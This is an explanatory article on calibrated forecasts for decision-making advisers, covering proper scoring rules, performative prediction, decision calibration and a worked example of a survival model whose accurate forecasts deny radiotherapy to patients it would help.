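# Calibrated confidence as a target for AI advice that changes what users do

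## What calibration promises and when a forecast changes its own outcome

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen as often as its forecasts imply. For example, 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance should happen. Meteorologists have judged rain forecasts this way for decades. Developers now apply the same standard to software that estimates a patient's risk of disease or a borrower's risk of default, and to chatbots that attach a confidence level to their answers. These systems are all advisers, meaning that they give a forecast to a user who then acts on it. Calibration is an attractive standard for advisers because anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can check it without knowing how the adviser works.

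Calibration developed as a standard in weather forecasting, where the forecast does not affect the weather, but forecasts about patients and borrowers can change what happens to them. When a doctor treats a patient because of a high risk score, the treatment lowers the risk, and the score then looks too high. Whether calibration is still the right target in such cases depends on exactly what it guarantees, which is less than the word suggests.

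### What the number promises

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025), a survey of the theory, gives the standard definition. A rain forecaster is perfectly calibrated if, for every probability v they announce, it rains on a fraction v of the days they announce it. Someone who says 60% on fifty days should see rain on about thirty of them. This definition averages over any other differences among the 60% days.

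Gopalan and Hu point out that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain for tomorrow while another, equally calibrated, gives 30%. Both can be calibrated because each number describes an average over a different collection of days.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without using the available evidence. Suppose the wind in a town blows from the west on half of all days and from the east on the rest, and it rains on 80% of west-wind days and 20% of east-wind days. A forecaster who checks the wind and says 80% or 20% accordingly is perfectly calibrated. So is one who ignores the wind and says 50% every day, because it rains on half of all days. This second forecaster is a base-rate forecaster, who only repeats the event's overall frequency, which the townspeople could look up once in an almanac. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) proves more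 generally that a predictor that ignores every observation and always returns the overall distribution is perfectly calibrated, just as the true probabilities are.

More careful forecasters have a milder form of the same problem, because they may give the same number to cases that differ. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated across the population but wrong for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to shift the overall figures. Multicalibration is a stronger requirement, under which forecasts must be calibrated within many subgroups at once, but it helps those patients only if someone included their subgroup.

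### Scoring a forecast

The two forecasters in the windy town are equally well calibrated, but a score can separate them. The most common score is the Brier loss, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The base-rate forecaster loses 0.25 whether or not it rains. The colleague who checks the wind loses 0.04 on days that go as expected and 0.64 on the others, an average of 0.16.

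To see where these figures come from, let q be the true probability of the event and p the forecast. With probability q the event happens and the loss is (1 − p)²; otherwise the loss is p². The expected loss is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero when the forecaster reports the true probability and grows as the report moves away from it, so forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call any rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Some sensible-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, without the square, a forecaster who believes in a 70% chance would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, and would learn to exaggerate.

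The other term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is. It peaks at 0.25 for an even chance and falls to zero for a certainty. The forecast can't change this term as long as q stays fixed. Gopalan and Hu observe that a high loss may mean that the world is random or that the forecaster has missed a pattern, and we can't tell which from the loss alone. The base-rate forecaster's loss of 0.25 is the same as the loss from a series of coin flips, but 0.16 of it comes from real unpredictability and 0.09 from ignoring the wind.

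In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) recalled a 1956 paper in which he had imagined paying a weatherman based on the probabilities the weatherman gave and the weather that followed. The payment had to give the weatherman an incentive to report what he really believed.

### From a probability to an action

Users mostly need the probability to make a decision, and how high it has to be depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Gopalan and Hu give the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, in whatever units the user cares about, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1 × (1 − p) from carrying the umbrella and 0.9 × p from leaving it at home. The two are equal at p = 0.1, so the user should take the umbrella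 whenever the forecast is 10% or more. In general, the threshold is the loss from acting needlessly divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to act when needed.

Both forecasters in the windy town are calibrated, but the better one is no more useful to the umbrella carrier. Forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80% are all above the carrier's threshold, so the carrier takes the umbrella every day whichever forecaster they listen to, with an average loss of 0.05. The better forecaster does help someone planning garden parties. Suppose moving a party indoors needlessly is a loss of 0.4 and having it rained on is a loss of 0.6, so the threshold for moving indoors is 40%. With a forecast of 50% every day, the host moves every party indoors, and the average loss is 0.20. With the wind-based forecasts, the host stays outdoors on the 20% days, and the average loss halves to 0.10.

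Gopalan and Hu show that if a forecaster is calibrated and the user has no other information, the user's best policy is to treat the forecast as the true probability, and that the user's average loss will then be exactly what the forecasts led the user to expect. The party host who hears 50% every day expects to lose 0.20 per party and does lose that much on average. A better forecast might still have led to better decisions.

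*Understanding the value of a forecast using an online game* works out what a forecast is worth in a farming game where players can buy forecasts before they plant. It puts the probability threshold for planting at one third. If all probabilities are equally likely, planting every field without a forecast returns a quarter of the crop's full value on average, and planting only above the threshold returns a third. The forecast is therefore worth a twelfth of the crop's value, all of it from leaving fields empty when the probability is below the threshold. On the opening turn, when crops are worth $1,450 in total, the forecast is worth about $121, and the most it can cost is $100.

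McCarthy had also wanted the weatherman to take the client's costs into account. If observations cost the weatherman money, the client needs a way to get him to make the ones the client would have paid for. McCarthy wrote that the answer amounts to selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. Under this arrangement, the adviser gains and loses as the user does.

### When the forecast moves the outcome

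So far we have assumed that q does not depend on the forecaster's choice of p. McCarthy made this explicit in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote the passage in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* and note that most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption, usually without stating it. The assumption is harmless when forecasting rain, but it fails for many of the things people now ask AI systems to predict.

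A forecast is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The simplest way to describe this influence is a reaction function f, where f(p) is the true probability of the event once forecast p is public. If f is constant, the forecast has no effect and everything above still applies. A forecast p is self-consistent, or a fixed point, if f(p) = p, which means it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

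Drivers' responses to traffic forecasts tend to make those forecasts wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest. As an invented example, suppose that when the system forecasts a jam with probability p, the true probability is f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the system forecasts a 0% chance of a jam, many drivers take the road and the true chance is 80%. If it then changes its forecast to 80%, most of them stay away and the true chance falls to 32%. The forecast matches the true chance only at 50%.

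Credit forecasts can instead help bring about the outcome they predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a bank may charge a customer more interest because a model rates them as likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Suppose f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, again with invented numbers. A customer rated at zero risk gets cheap credit and has a 30% chance of defaulting, while one rated as certain to default has an 80% chance. The self-consistent forecast is 60%. An auditor who checked the bank's record would find that 60% of the customers rated at 60% had defaulted, but could not tell from the record that cheaper loans would have halved that figure.

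### An old problem in social science

Long before machine learning, economists and sociologists worried that a forecast could change its own outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. He argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself.

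The sociologist Robert K. Merton named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but prompts behaviour that makes it true. His example is the Last National Bank, which is sound until depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their money, the queues frighten other depositors, and the bank fails within two days. Predictions of the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton calls the result of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right all along. A footnote mentions the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that it fails to come true.

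Merton's requirement that the belief start out false is hard to apply when there was no settled fact beforehand. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by asking what would have happened had the belief been different. If a teacher's high opinion of a pupil leads to better teaching and then to better results, and a low opinion would have led to worse ones, the opinion produced the result. If the pupil would have done equally well regardless, the teacher was right but did not cause the result. Biggs adds that the people involved typically mistake one case for the other. A calibration check can lead to the same mistake because it compares forecasts with actual outcomes, not with the outcomes that other forecasts would have produced.

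Grunberg and Modigliani replied mathematically to Morgenstern's pessimism in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They distinguished private predictions, which nobody hears, from public ones, and asked whether a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing candidate (an underdog effect). All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction function is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast produce small changes in the response.

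Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The horizontal axis shows the forecast and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of f starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. A pencil that traces the curve without leaving the square or lifting off the paper has to touch the diagonal, and any point where it does gives a self-consistent forecast.

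Even when the theorem applies, the forecaster has to know f to find the point. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, which a forecaster may never learn. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. f can also be discontinuous. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised Covid example in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a surge is above 50%. The surge always comes without distancing and never comes with it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore wrong because no surge follows, and any forecast of 50% or less is wrong because one does.

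*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster can always find calibrated predictions efficiently from data, however abruptly people react. This is possible because the forecaster may randomise, and because calibration is judged by average errors across a chosen family of tests instead of by whether f(p) = p for each number. In the Covid example, the forecaster could alternate at random between 49.9% and 50.1%. Surges would follow half the forecasts, which average 50%, so a test too coarse to distinguish 49.9% from 50.1% would detect no error, even though each forecast missed by about fifty points.

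Perdomo acknowledges that calibration of this kind may not be worth having, and proves that a fully calibrated predictor can have the highest squared error of all the alternatives when each is scored on the outcomes it would itself cause. In the extreme case, people react so strongly that f(p) = p for every p, so every forecast is self-consistent. A forecaster who chooses 50% is then perfectly calibrated but has a Brier loss of 0.25, while one who chooses 0% or 100% is equally calibrated and has a loss of 0.

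The split of the Brier loss explains what has gone wrong. With a reaction function in place of a fixed q, the expected loss becomes (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), so the forecast affects both terms. As a comment under *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* notes, a forecaster can gain points by being more accurate and also by making the outcome more predictable. For the bank customer with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p, the self-consistent forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 100% is wrong by twenty points, since the customer then defaults with probability 80%, but its expected loss is only 0.20. A forecaster who understood the bank and wanted the best score would therefore announce 100%, raising the customer's chance of default by a third, from 60% to 80%. In the usual terminology, 100% is performatively optimal here because it has the best expected score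 once its own effect counts, but it is not the best forecast for the customer.

### Objectives for an adviser

An adviser whose users act on its forecasts can be judged against three objectives. Proper scoring rules give the adviser its best expected score when it reports its true belief, provided that the report cannot affect the outcome. Decision calibration requires that, for a stated set of users, the loss they expect from acting on the forecasts equals their actual loss on average. Performative stability requires that a forecast or model stays the same when it is retrained on the data its own use produces.

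An adviser can also forecast the outcome of each action the user might take, instead of giving a single probability. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank forecast the risk of default at each interest rate, so that the forecast includes the rate's effect on the risk. Boeken and colleagues point out that climate scientists already work this way when they project temperatures separately for each scenario of future air pollution. In the Covid example, where no single number could be right, the adviser can give a conditional forecast of a 100% chance of a surge without distancing and a 0% chance with it. Both numbers remain correct whatever the policy makers do.

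## A skin-lesion classifier with calibrated confidence and wrong treatment decisions

A doctor looking at a mole has several diagnoses to consider. Suppose a classifier examines photographs of a group of similar lesions and gives each one a 60% chance of being benign, a 10% chance of being melanoma and a 30% chance of being some other, less urgent condition. In fact, 60% of the lesions are benign, 30% are melanomas and 10% are something else. The classifier's top answer, "benign", has 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. A developer who checks only the confidence of the top answer, as is common, will find nothing wrong.

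The doctor has to decide whether to take a biopsy. Suppose missing a melanoma is a loss of 10 and a biopsy is a loss of 2 whatever it finds. At the reported probability of 0.1, skipping the biopsy has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is less than 2, so the doctor skips it. But the real probability is 0.3, so the real expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Over a hundred such patients, the doctor loses 300 on average instead of the expected 100, and would have lost 200 by taking a biopsy every time.

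### Matching the loss users expect to the loss they suffer

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed decision calibration to prevent the unpleasant surprise and the bad choice. They were thinking of a company that sells one classifier to many clinics without knowing which treatments each clinic offers or how it weighs different mistakes.

Write p̂(X) for the probabilities the classifier reports for a patient with features X, and p*(X) for the true ones. A loss function ℓ(y, a) gives a user's loss from action a when the diagnosis is y, and a decision rule δ turns each report into an action. The classifier is decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

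E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂(X)))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂(X)))], with Ŷ drawn from p̂(X) and Y drawn from p*(X),

for every ℓ in the set and every δ that is the best response to the reports under some loss function in the set. The left side is the average loss if diagnoses really followed the reported probabilities, and a clinic can compute it before it knows a single diagnosis. The right side is the average loss the clinic will suffer. For the doctor who skips the biopsy, the left side is 1 and the right side is 3.

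Zhao and colleagues derive two guarantees. The first, accurate loss estimation, is the equation applied to the user's own rule. It helps a hospital that can't follow up all its patients and may never learn what some of them had. The second, no regret, means the rule that looks best for a user according to the reports does at least as well in reality as any rule designed for another loss function in the set.

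No regret follows because the equation must hold even when ℓ is one user's loss function and δ is the best rule for another user. A clinic with loss function ℓ chooses the rule δ that minimises its expected loss according to the reports, so the expected loss from δ is no greater than that from a rival rule δ′. By the equation, each rule's expected loss equals its real loss. The real loss from δ is therefore no greater than that from δ′, even though nobody has compared the two rules on real patients.

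Both guarantees hold on average across patients, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a clinic can't promise them to any one patient. The guarantees also cover only decision rules that use the report alone, so a doctor who knows that melanoma runs in a patient's family may still do better by overriding the report.

### Which users each kind of calibration protects

The same paper shows that several older kinds of calibration are special cases of decision calibration, each for a particular set of users. Confidence calibration, the check that the lesion classifier passed, is equivalent to decision calibration for people who either name a diagnosis or say "I don't know". They lose nothing for a right answer, 1 for any wrong one and some fixed amount between 0 and 1 for declining to answer. The doctor is not one of these people, because mistaking a melanoma for a benign mole is far worse than the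 reverse.

Classwise calibration checks the probabilities for each diagnosis separately. It is equivalent to decision calibration for users who care about one condition at a time and lose different amounts from false positives and false negatives. This check would have caught the error, since 30% of lesions given a 10% melanoma forecast were melanomas. It offers no general guarantee to a clinic that must weigh several conditions when choosing a treatment.

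Distribution calibration is the strictest of the three. Among all patients who receive the same full list of probabilities, the diagnoses must occur in exactly those proportions. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to decision calibration for every possible loss function, so it protects all users, however they weigh different mistakes.

These distinctions largely disappear for an event with only two outcomes, such as whether it rains. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, show that ordinary calibration and decision calibration then coincide, given a suitable choice of loss functions, so a calibrated rain forecaster is already decision-calibrated. Decision calibration is therefore mostly useful for advisers that choose among many possible outcomes.

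### Why fewer actions need less data

Distribution calibration would solve this problem if anyone could check it, but a classifier can give too many different reports. If it rounds every probability to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible reports for two diagnoses, 8,008 for seven and about 20 million for twenty. For each report, an auditor would need enough patients to compare the predicted probabilities with their actual diagnoses. In general, the number of possible reports can grow exponentially with the number of classes, and so can the amount of data needed.

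Zhao and colleagues avoid this by limiting the number of actions. If a doctor's only choice is whether to take a biopsy, all possible reports fall into two groups, and differences within a group don't affect what the doctor does. So the auditor only needs the average report in each group to match the average outcome there. This has to hold for every division that some loss function could produce. Expected loss is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the boundaries between groups are always flat, and so for users with K actions, the number of examples needed to check all the divisions at once grows only polynomially with K and the number of classes.

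Any single user loses little by this shortcut. Suppose the doctor replaces each report with the average of all reports that lead to the same action. The resulting reports, at most K of them, satisfy distribution calibration, and the doctor still takes the same action for every patient. Another clinic with a different loss function would group the reports differently and get its own fully calibrated version of the same classifier.

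The paper also gives an algorithm for repairing a classifier that fails the test. It needs labelled examples from outside the training data and a tolerance ε. It first searches for the division into K groups with the largest total gap between reports and outcomes. It then calculates the average error for each diagnosis within each group and adds it to every report in that group, adjusting the result if a probability falls outside 0 to 1. Suppose the group for which the doctor skips the biopsy consists of the lesions described above. The correction adds 20 points to melanoma and takes 20 from "other", so the report becomes 60%, 30% and 10%. Skipping the biopsy now has an expected loss of 3, so the doctor does one, and the expected and real losses are both 2.

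Correcting reports can move them into different groups, so the algorithm repeats the search until no division has a gap above ε. Each round reduces the squared error of the forecasts, which can't fall below zero, so the process ends within a number of rounds proportional to K/ε². Searching over all sharp divisions is slow, so in practice Zhao and colleagues allow each report to belong partly to several groups, which lets them use gradient descent.

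The squared error also guards against a trivial solution, since a forecaster that always predicts the base rate is perfectly decision calibrated too. Recalibration starts from a trained classifier and never increases its squared error (up to sampling error), so it keeps what the classifier has learned.

### Tests on skin lesions and ImageNet

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues tried the algorithm on HAM10000, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs in seven diagnostic categories. Their classifier, built on a 2017 network design, was about 90% accurate. They used about 15% of the images for recalibration and another 10% for the final test.

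In one test, a hospital chose between treating and not treating, with a high loss for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and a moderate one for treating a benign lesion. Across random splits of the data, the hospital's true loss was generally much greater than the loss it expected based on the reports. After recalibration, the true and expected losses almost matched.

They then drew 500 random loss functions for users choosing among three actions. Both the average and the worst gap between expected and true loss shrank, mostly within about five rounds. The gaps shrank more than with Dirichlet calibration, an established method that adjusts the whole list of probabilities with one formula. The losses themselves improved only slightly, with accuracy up by 0.40% and squared error down by 0.010, so users mainly gained a better estimate of how much they would lose. The random loss functions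 are also unrepresentative of real clinics, since a random draw may well assign a lower loss to ignoring a melanoma than to treating it.

A harder test used ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in up to 1,000 categories, with 40,000 images for recalibration and 10,000 for testing. The gap still shrank with all 1,000 categories, but by less. The algorithm also needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting the recalibration images. Accuracy rose by 0.30% and squared error fell by 0.00173. Dirichlet calibration did reasonably well with ten categories but very badly with 1,000.

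### What miscalibration costs a user

Decision calibration concerns whether a user's expectations are right. A related approach measures how much the user would gain from corrected forecasts. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, begin with a case where the user would gain nothing. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and 60% on the rest. It rains on 20% of the days with a 40% forecast and 80% of the days with a 60% forecast. The usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average distance between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Here it is 0.2, which is large. But someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not would make the same choice every day if the forecasts were corrected to 20% and 80%.

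Another user of the same forecasts could be worse off for following them. Suppose this person loses 0.7 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 0.3 by getting wet, so the threshold for taking an umbrella is a 70% chance of rain. When the forecast is 60%, they leave the umbrella at home and lose 0.24 on average, when taking it would have lost them 0.14. Half of all days have this forecast, so the miscalibration adds 0.05 to their average loss.

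Hu and Wu define the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) as the most that any user could gain from recalibrated forecasts, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1 and any number of actions. A CDL of zero means the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and a small CDL means no user loses much by taking them at face value. They show that the CDL is always between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE.

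Gopalan and Hu give examples close to each end of this wide range. In the first, a forecaster says 50% every day and it rains on 55% of days. Someone who has to guess "rain" or "dry" and breaks the tie in favour of "dry" is right 45% of the time instead of 55%, a loss of 0.10 from an ECE of 0.05. In the second, the forecasts are spread evenly over almost the whole interval from 0 to 1, and each is five points too high. The ECE is still 0.05, but a user makes a mistake only when their threshold falls between the forecast and the true probability, which happens on about one day in twenty. The choice on those days is close anyway, so the CDL is only about 0.0025.

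Hu and Wu give a method for forecasters who learn as they go. Its expected CDL over T forecasts shrinks in proportion to log T/√T, even if an adversary chooses the weather to make the forecasts do badly. No method can guarantee that the ECE shrinks as fast.

### Choosing between forecasters

An adviser's CDL compares it only with a corrected version of itself. As *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out, this does not show which of two models would serve a provider's users better, or even whether a perfectly calibrated model beats a miscalibrated one. In the umbrella example, the miscalibrated forecasts are more useful. It rains on half of all days, so a forecaster who always says 50% has a CDL of zero, but someone relying on that forecaster makes the right choice about the umbrella only half the time. Someone relying on the miscalibrated forecasts of 40% and 60%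 is right 80% of the time.

In the windy town, the better of two calibrated forecasters helped the party host but not the umbrella carrier. The same can happen even if two users face equally hard decisions. Derr and colleagues prove this with a general construction, but numbers make it easier to follow. Of 900 patients, 300 have a disease. Clinic A loses 0.4 for each missed case and 0.6 for each healthy person treated, so it treats above a 60% risk. Clinic B loses 0.8 for each missed case and 0.2 for each healthy person treated, so it treats above 20%. If the clinics know only that a third of patients are ill, A treats nobody and loses 300 × 0.4 = 120, while B treats everybody and loses 600 × 0.2 = 120.

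Now an adviser gives 100 of the ill patients a 100% risk and everyone else a 25% risk. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 200 of the remaining 800 patients are ill. Clinic A treats the 100 certain cases, and its loss falls to 200 × 0.4 = 80. Clinic B still treats everyone, so its loss stays at 120.

Derr and colleagues concede that the forecaster in their proof is unrealistic because it knows each outcome in advance. But a blood test that is never positive in healthy people and detects a third of ill people would produce exactly the forecasts in this example. Even when both clinics are guaranteed not to regret trusting the forecasts, one of them may get all of the benefit.

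### Estimating the loss from real records

An auditor has to estimate any of these measures from a limited record of forecasts and outcomes. ECE is poorly suited to this because a tiny change in the forecasts can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu consider a forecaster who says 50% for two equally common cases, one where the event always happens and one where it never does. The ECE is zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.1% for the first case and 49.9% for the second, the ECE rises to 0.499. Grouping the forecasts into equal bins does not reliably help, because the result is either zero or nearly a half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even.

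CDL has a similar problem. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts fall anywhere between one third and two thirds. In a finite record no two forecasts are the same, so each has only one outcome attached to it. With hindsight, a user could treat a 51.27% forecast of rain as 100% because it rained on the one day with that forecast. Every forecast is at least a third away from its outcome, so these changes appear to reduce Brier loss by at least 1/9 per forecast, however long the record, and the forecaster looks bad despite being perfectly calibrated. They conclude that no measure can both limit the regret of every user who responds exactly to the forecasts and approach zero on growing samples of calibrated forecasts.

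One solution, proposed in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025), is to allow only hindsight corrections of a chosen kind. If the corrections must preserve the order of the forecasts, so that a higher one never becomes lower than another, an auditor can estimate the resulting loss efficiently. Surprisingly, requiring the corrections to be smooth does not make this possible. The result supports the common practice of recalibrating with isotonic regression, which already looks for the best order-preserving correction. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the output of isotonic regression competes with the best such correction under every proper scoring rule at once. However, the measure can overlook a forecaster when rain is more frequent on days given a 30% chance than on days given 40%, because correcting those forecasts would reverse their order.

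Bairaktari and colleagues prefer to keep the full guarantee and change how users respond. If users round the forecasts before acting, many days share the same rounded forecast, so a single wet day no longer has much effect. An older version of this idea, which uses the ECE instead of CDL, works best when the number of bins is near the cube root of the number of forecasts, or about ten for a thousand forecasts. Their new measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss, can be estimated at a nearly optimal rate. This approach requires users to round the forecasts, which they can control even though they can't control the forecaster's mistakes.

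### Risk aversion and errors that cancel

Users' behaviour also matters when outcomes are quantities, such as the returns on several investments. A forecast of the average return is enough for an investor whose loss is proportional to the return, but not for one who fears ruin, because a safe asset that returns nothing and an even bet on gaining or losing half the money have the same average return. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends decision calibration to such users by having the adviser also forecast whatever other features of the outcome are needed to express the loss.

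The number of features, m, can be very large or infinite. Tang and colleagues prove that if users always pick the action with the lowest expected loss, the number of examples needed to check decision calibration grows at least as fast as √m. That number does not depend on m if users respond smoothly, choosing better actions more often but not always. Under one standard version of this model, a doctor who expects to lose 1 by skipping a biopsy and 2 by doing it would skip it about 73% of the time. With smooth responses, the number of examples depends on the number of actions and the tolerance ε. It grows as 1/ε⁴, compared with the 1/ε⁶ they estimate for a version of the 2021 algorithm adapted to finite samples, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times as much data instead of 64. Economists have long used smooth responses to describe how people choose, but the result does not cover a clinic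 with a fixed treatment threshold, because its responses are not smooth.

Another line of work audits only the decisions that users have specified beforehand. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) introduces utility calibration, which groups cases by how well the user expects to do and checks whether the user does that well on average. The check stays manageable with many classes, but it can miss errors that offset each other. Suppose that leaving a lesion alone is a loss of 10 if it is an aggressive cancer, 2 if it is a slow-growing one and 0 if it is benign. For a group of lesions, a classifier estimates a 30% chance of cancer and that half of cancers are aggressive, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. In fact, 20% of the lesions are cancers and seven in eight of those are aggressive, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. The classifier gets the expected loss right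 even though it overstates the risk of cancer and understates how dangerous the cancers are.

In *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026) prove that when diagnoses form a tree like this one, the error in the total equals the sum of the errors at each branching. In the lesion example, these are −0.6 for "cancer or not" and +0.6 for "aggressive or not". Futami et al. propose checking each branching separately and correcting only those that fail. On simulated data, correcting the total alone left errors at the branchings however many examples they used, while their method reduced both the error in the total and the errors at the branchings.

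Futami and colleagues also tested the corrections on SUPPORT2, records of seriously ill adults in hospital, with five outcomes and nine ways of valuing treatment choices. With utilities ranging from −1 to 1, the average utility calibration error across six types of model was 0.167 before correction. Correcting the total reduced it to 0.039, and correcting branch by branch reduced it to 0.036. They note that matching expected and realised utility does not by itself make the decisions optimal. A hospital may know exactly how much its current policy loses and still not know that another policy would lose less.

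### Where the outcome does not depend on the action

In the equation that defines decision calibration, the true outcome Y comes from p*(X), which depends on the patient's features and not on what the doctor does. This is correct for a biopsy, because the biopsy doesn't affect whether the lesion is a melanoma. But if the classifier forecasts whether the patient will be alive in five years, and the doctor uses the forecast to choose a treatment, each decision rule leads to different true probabilities, while the equation has only one p*. Calibration Decision Loss and its successors make the same assumption when they score other actions against the recorded outcomes, as if those patients would have fared the same under any treatment.

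## A survival model that denies radiotherapy to the patients it helps

Palliative radiotherapy can ease symptoms and sometimes lengthen life for people with end-stage cancer, but it has side effects, and specialists advise hospitals to give it to fewer patients. Suppose a cancer centre that used to treat everyone decides to treat only those likely to live longest, because it thinks the side effects are worth bearing only for them. Its researchers use old patient records to build a model that forecasts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they get low forecasts and the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now turning away the patients who would benefit and treating the ones who don't.

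In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) use this hypothetical case to show how a model can harm patients and still look accurate. Doctors do reason this way in practice. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for example, exists partly to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

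### What the centre would see

In this invented example, the centre has 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 40% of the fast group and 70% of the slow group survive six months. Without it, survival is 20% in the fast group and still 70% in the slow group. Everyone in the old records had radiotherapy, so the model forecasts 40% and 70%, and both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. The centre then treats only patients with a forecast above 50%. Survival in the fast group falls to 20%, so 20 more patients die within six months.

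Hospitals often judge such models by their AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the appendix to their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that with only two possible forecasts, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher forecast and the share of non-survivors who had the lower one. Before the new policy, 70 of the 110 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 90 patients who died had fast ones, so the AUC was about 0.65. Afterwards, the shares were 70 of 90 and 80 of 110, and the AUC rose to about 0.75.

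The Brier loss improves too, from 0.225 to 0.205, even though the forecast for the fast group is now wrong by 20 points. Outcomes are more predictable in a group where 80% of patients die than in one where 60% do, and this lowers the loss by more than the forecast error raises it.

Only a calibration check would reveal a problem, because 20% of the patients with a 40% forecast survive. The usual response is to update the model on recent data. The new forecasts, 20% and 70%, are calibrated but fall on the same sides of the threshold as before, so the centre makes the same treatment decisions. The model is now performatively stable, since retraining it on the same kind of data would not change it. If the centre used the new forecasts to predict survival if it treated everyone again, it would expect 20% of the fast group to survive, but 40% would.

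The centre could have met its original aim without any extra deaths. Treating only the fast group would keep 110 of the 200 patients alive, as many as treating everyone, and half as many people would suffer side effects. The policy it chose keeps 90 alive, the same number as treating nobody.

### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful to a group if that group does worse than under the old policy. They prove their results for a simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group whose forecast is above a threshold.

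Only one group's treatment changes in this setting. Suppose treatment makes the predicted event more likely in both groups, as when radiotherapy improves survival. If the hospital used to treat everyone, the group with the lower forecast loses treatment and the event becomes less likely in that group. If it used to treat no one, the group with the higher forecast gains treatment and the event becomes more likely there. The AUC rises in both cases, so the model is self-fulfilling. If treatment instead makes the event less likely in both groups, the AUC falls. These results hold regardless of how well the model performed on the old records.

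A policy harms a group if it takes away a treatment that was helping or adds one that hurts. This condition doesn't depend on the model's past accuracy either, so even a successful validation at another hospital can't rule out harm.

Combining the two results shows what a change in AUC means in each situation:

| Patients treated under the new policy | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
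|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with the best outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
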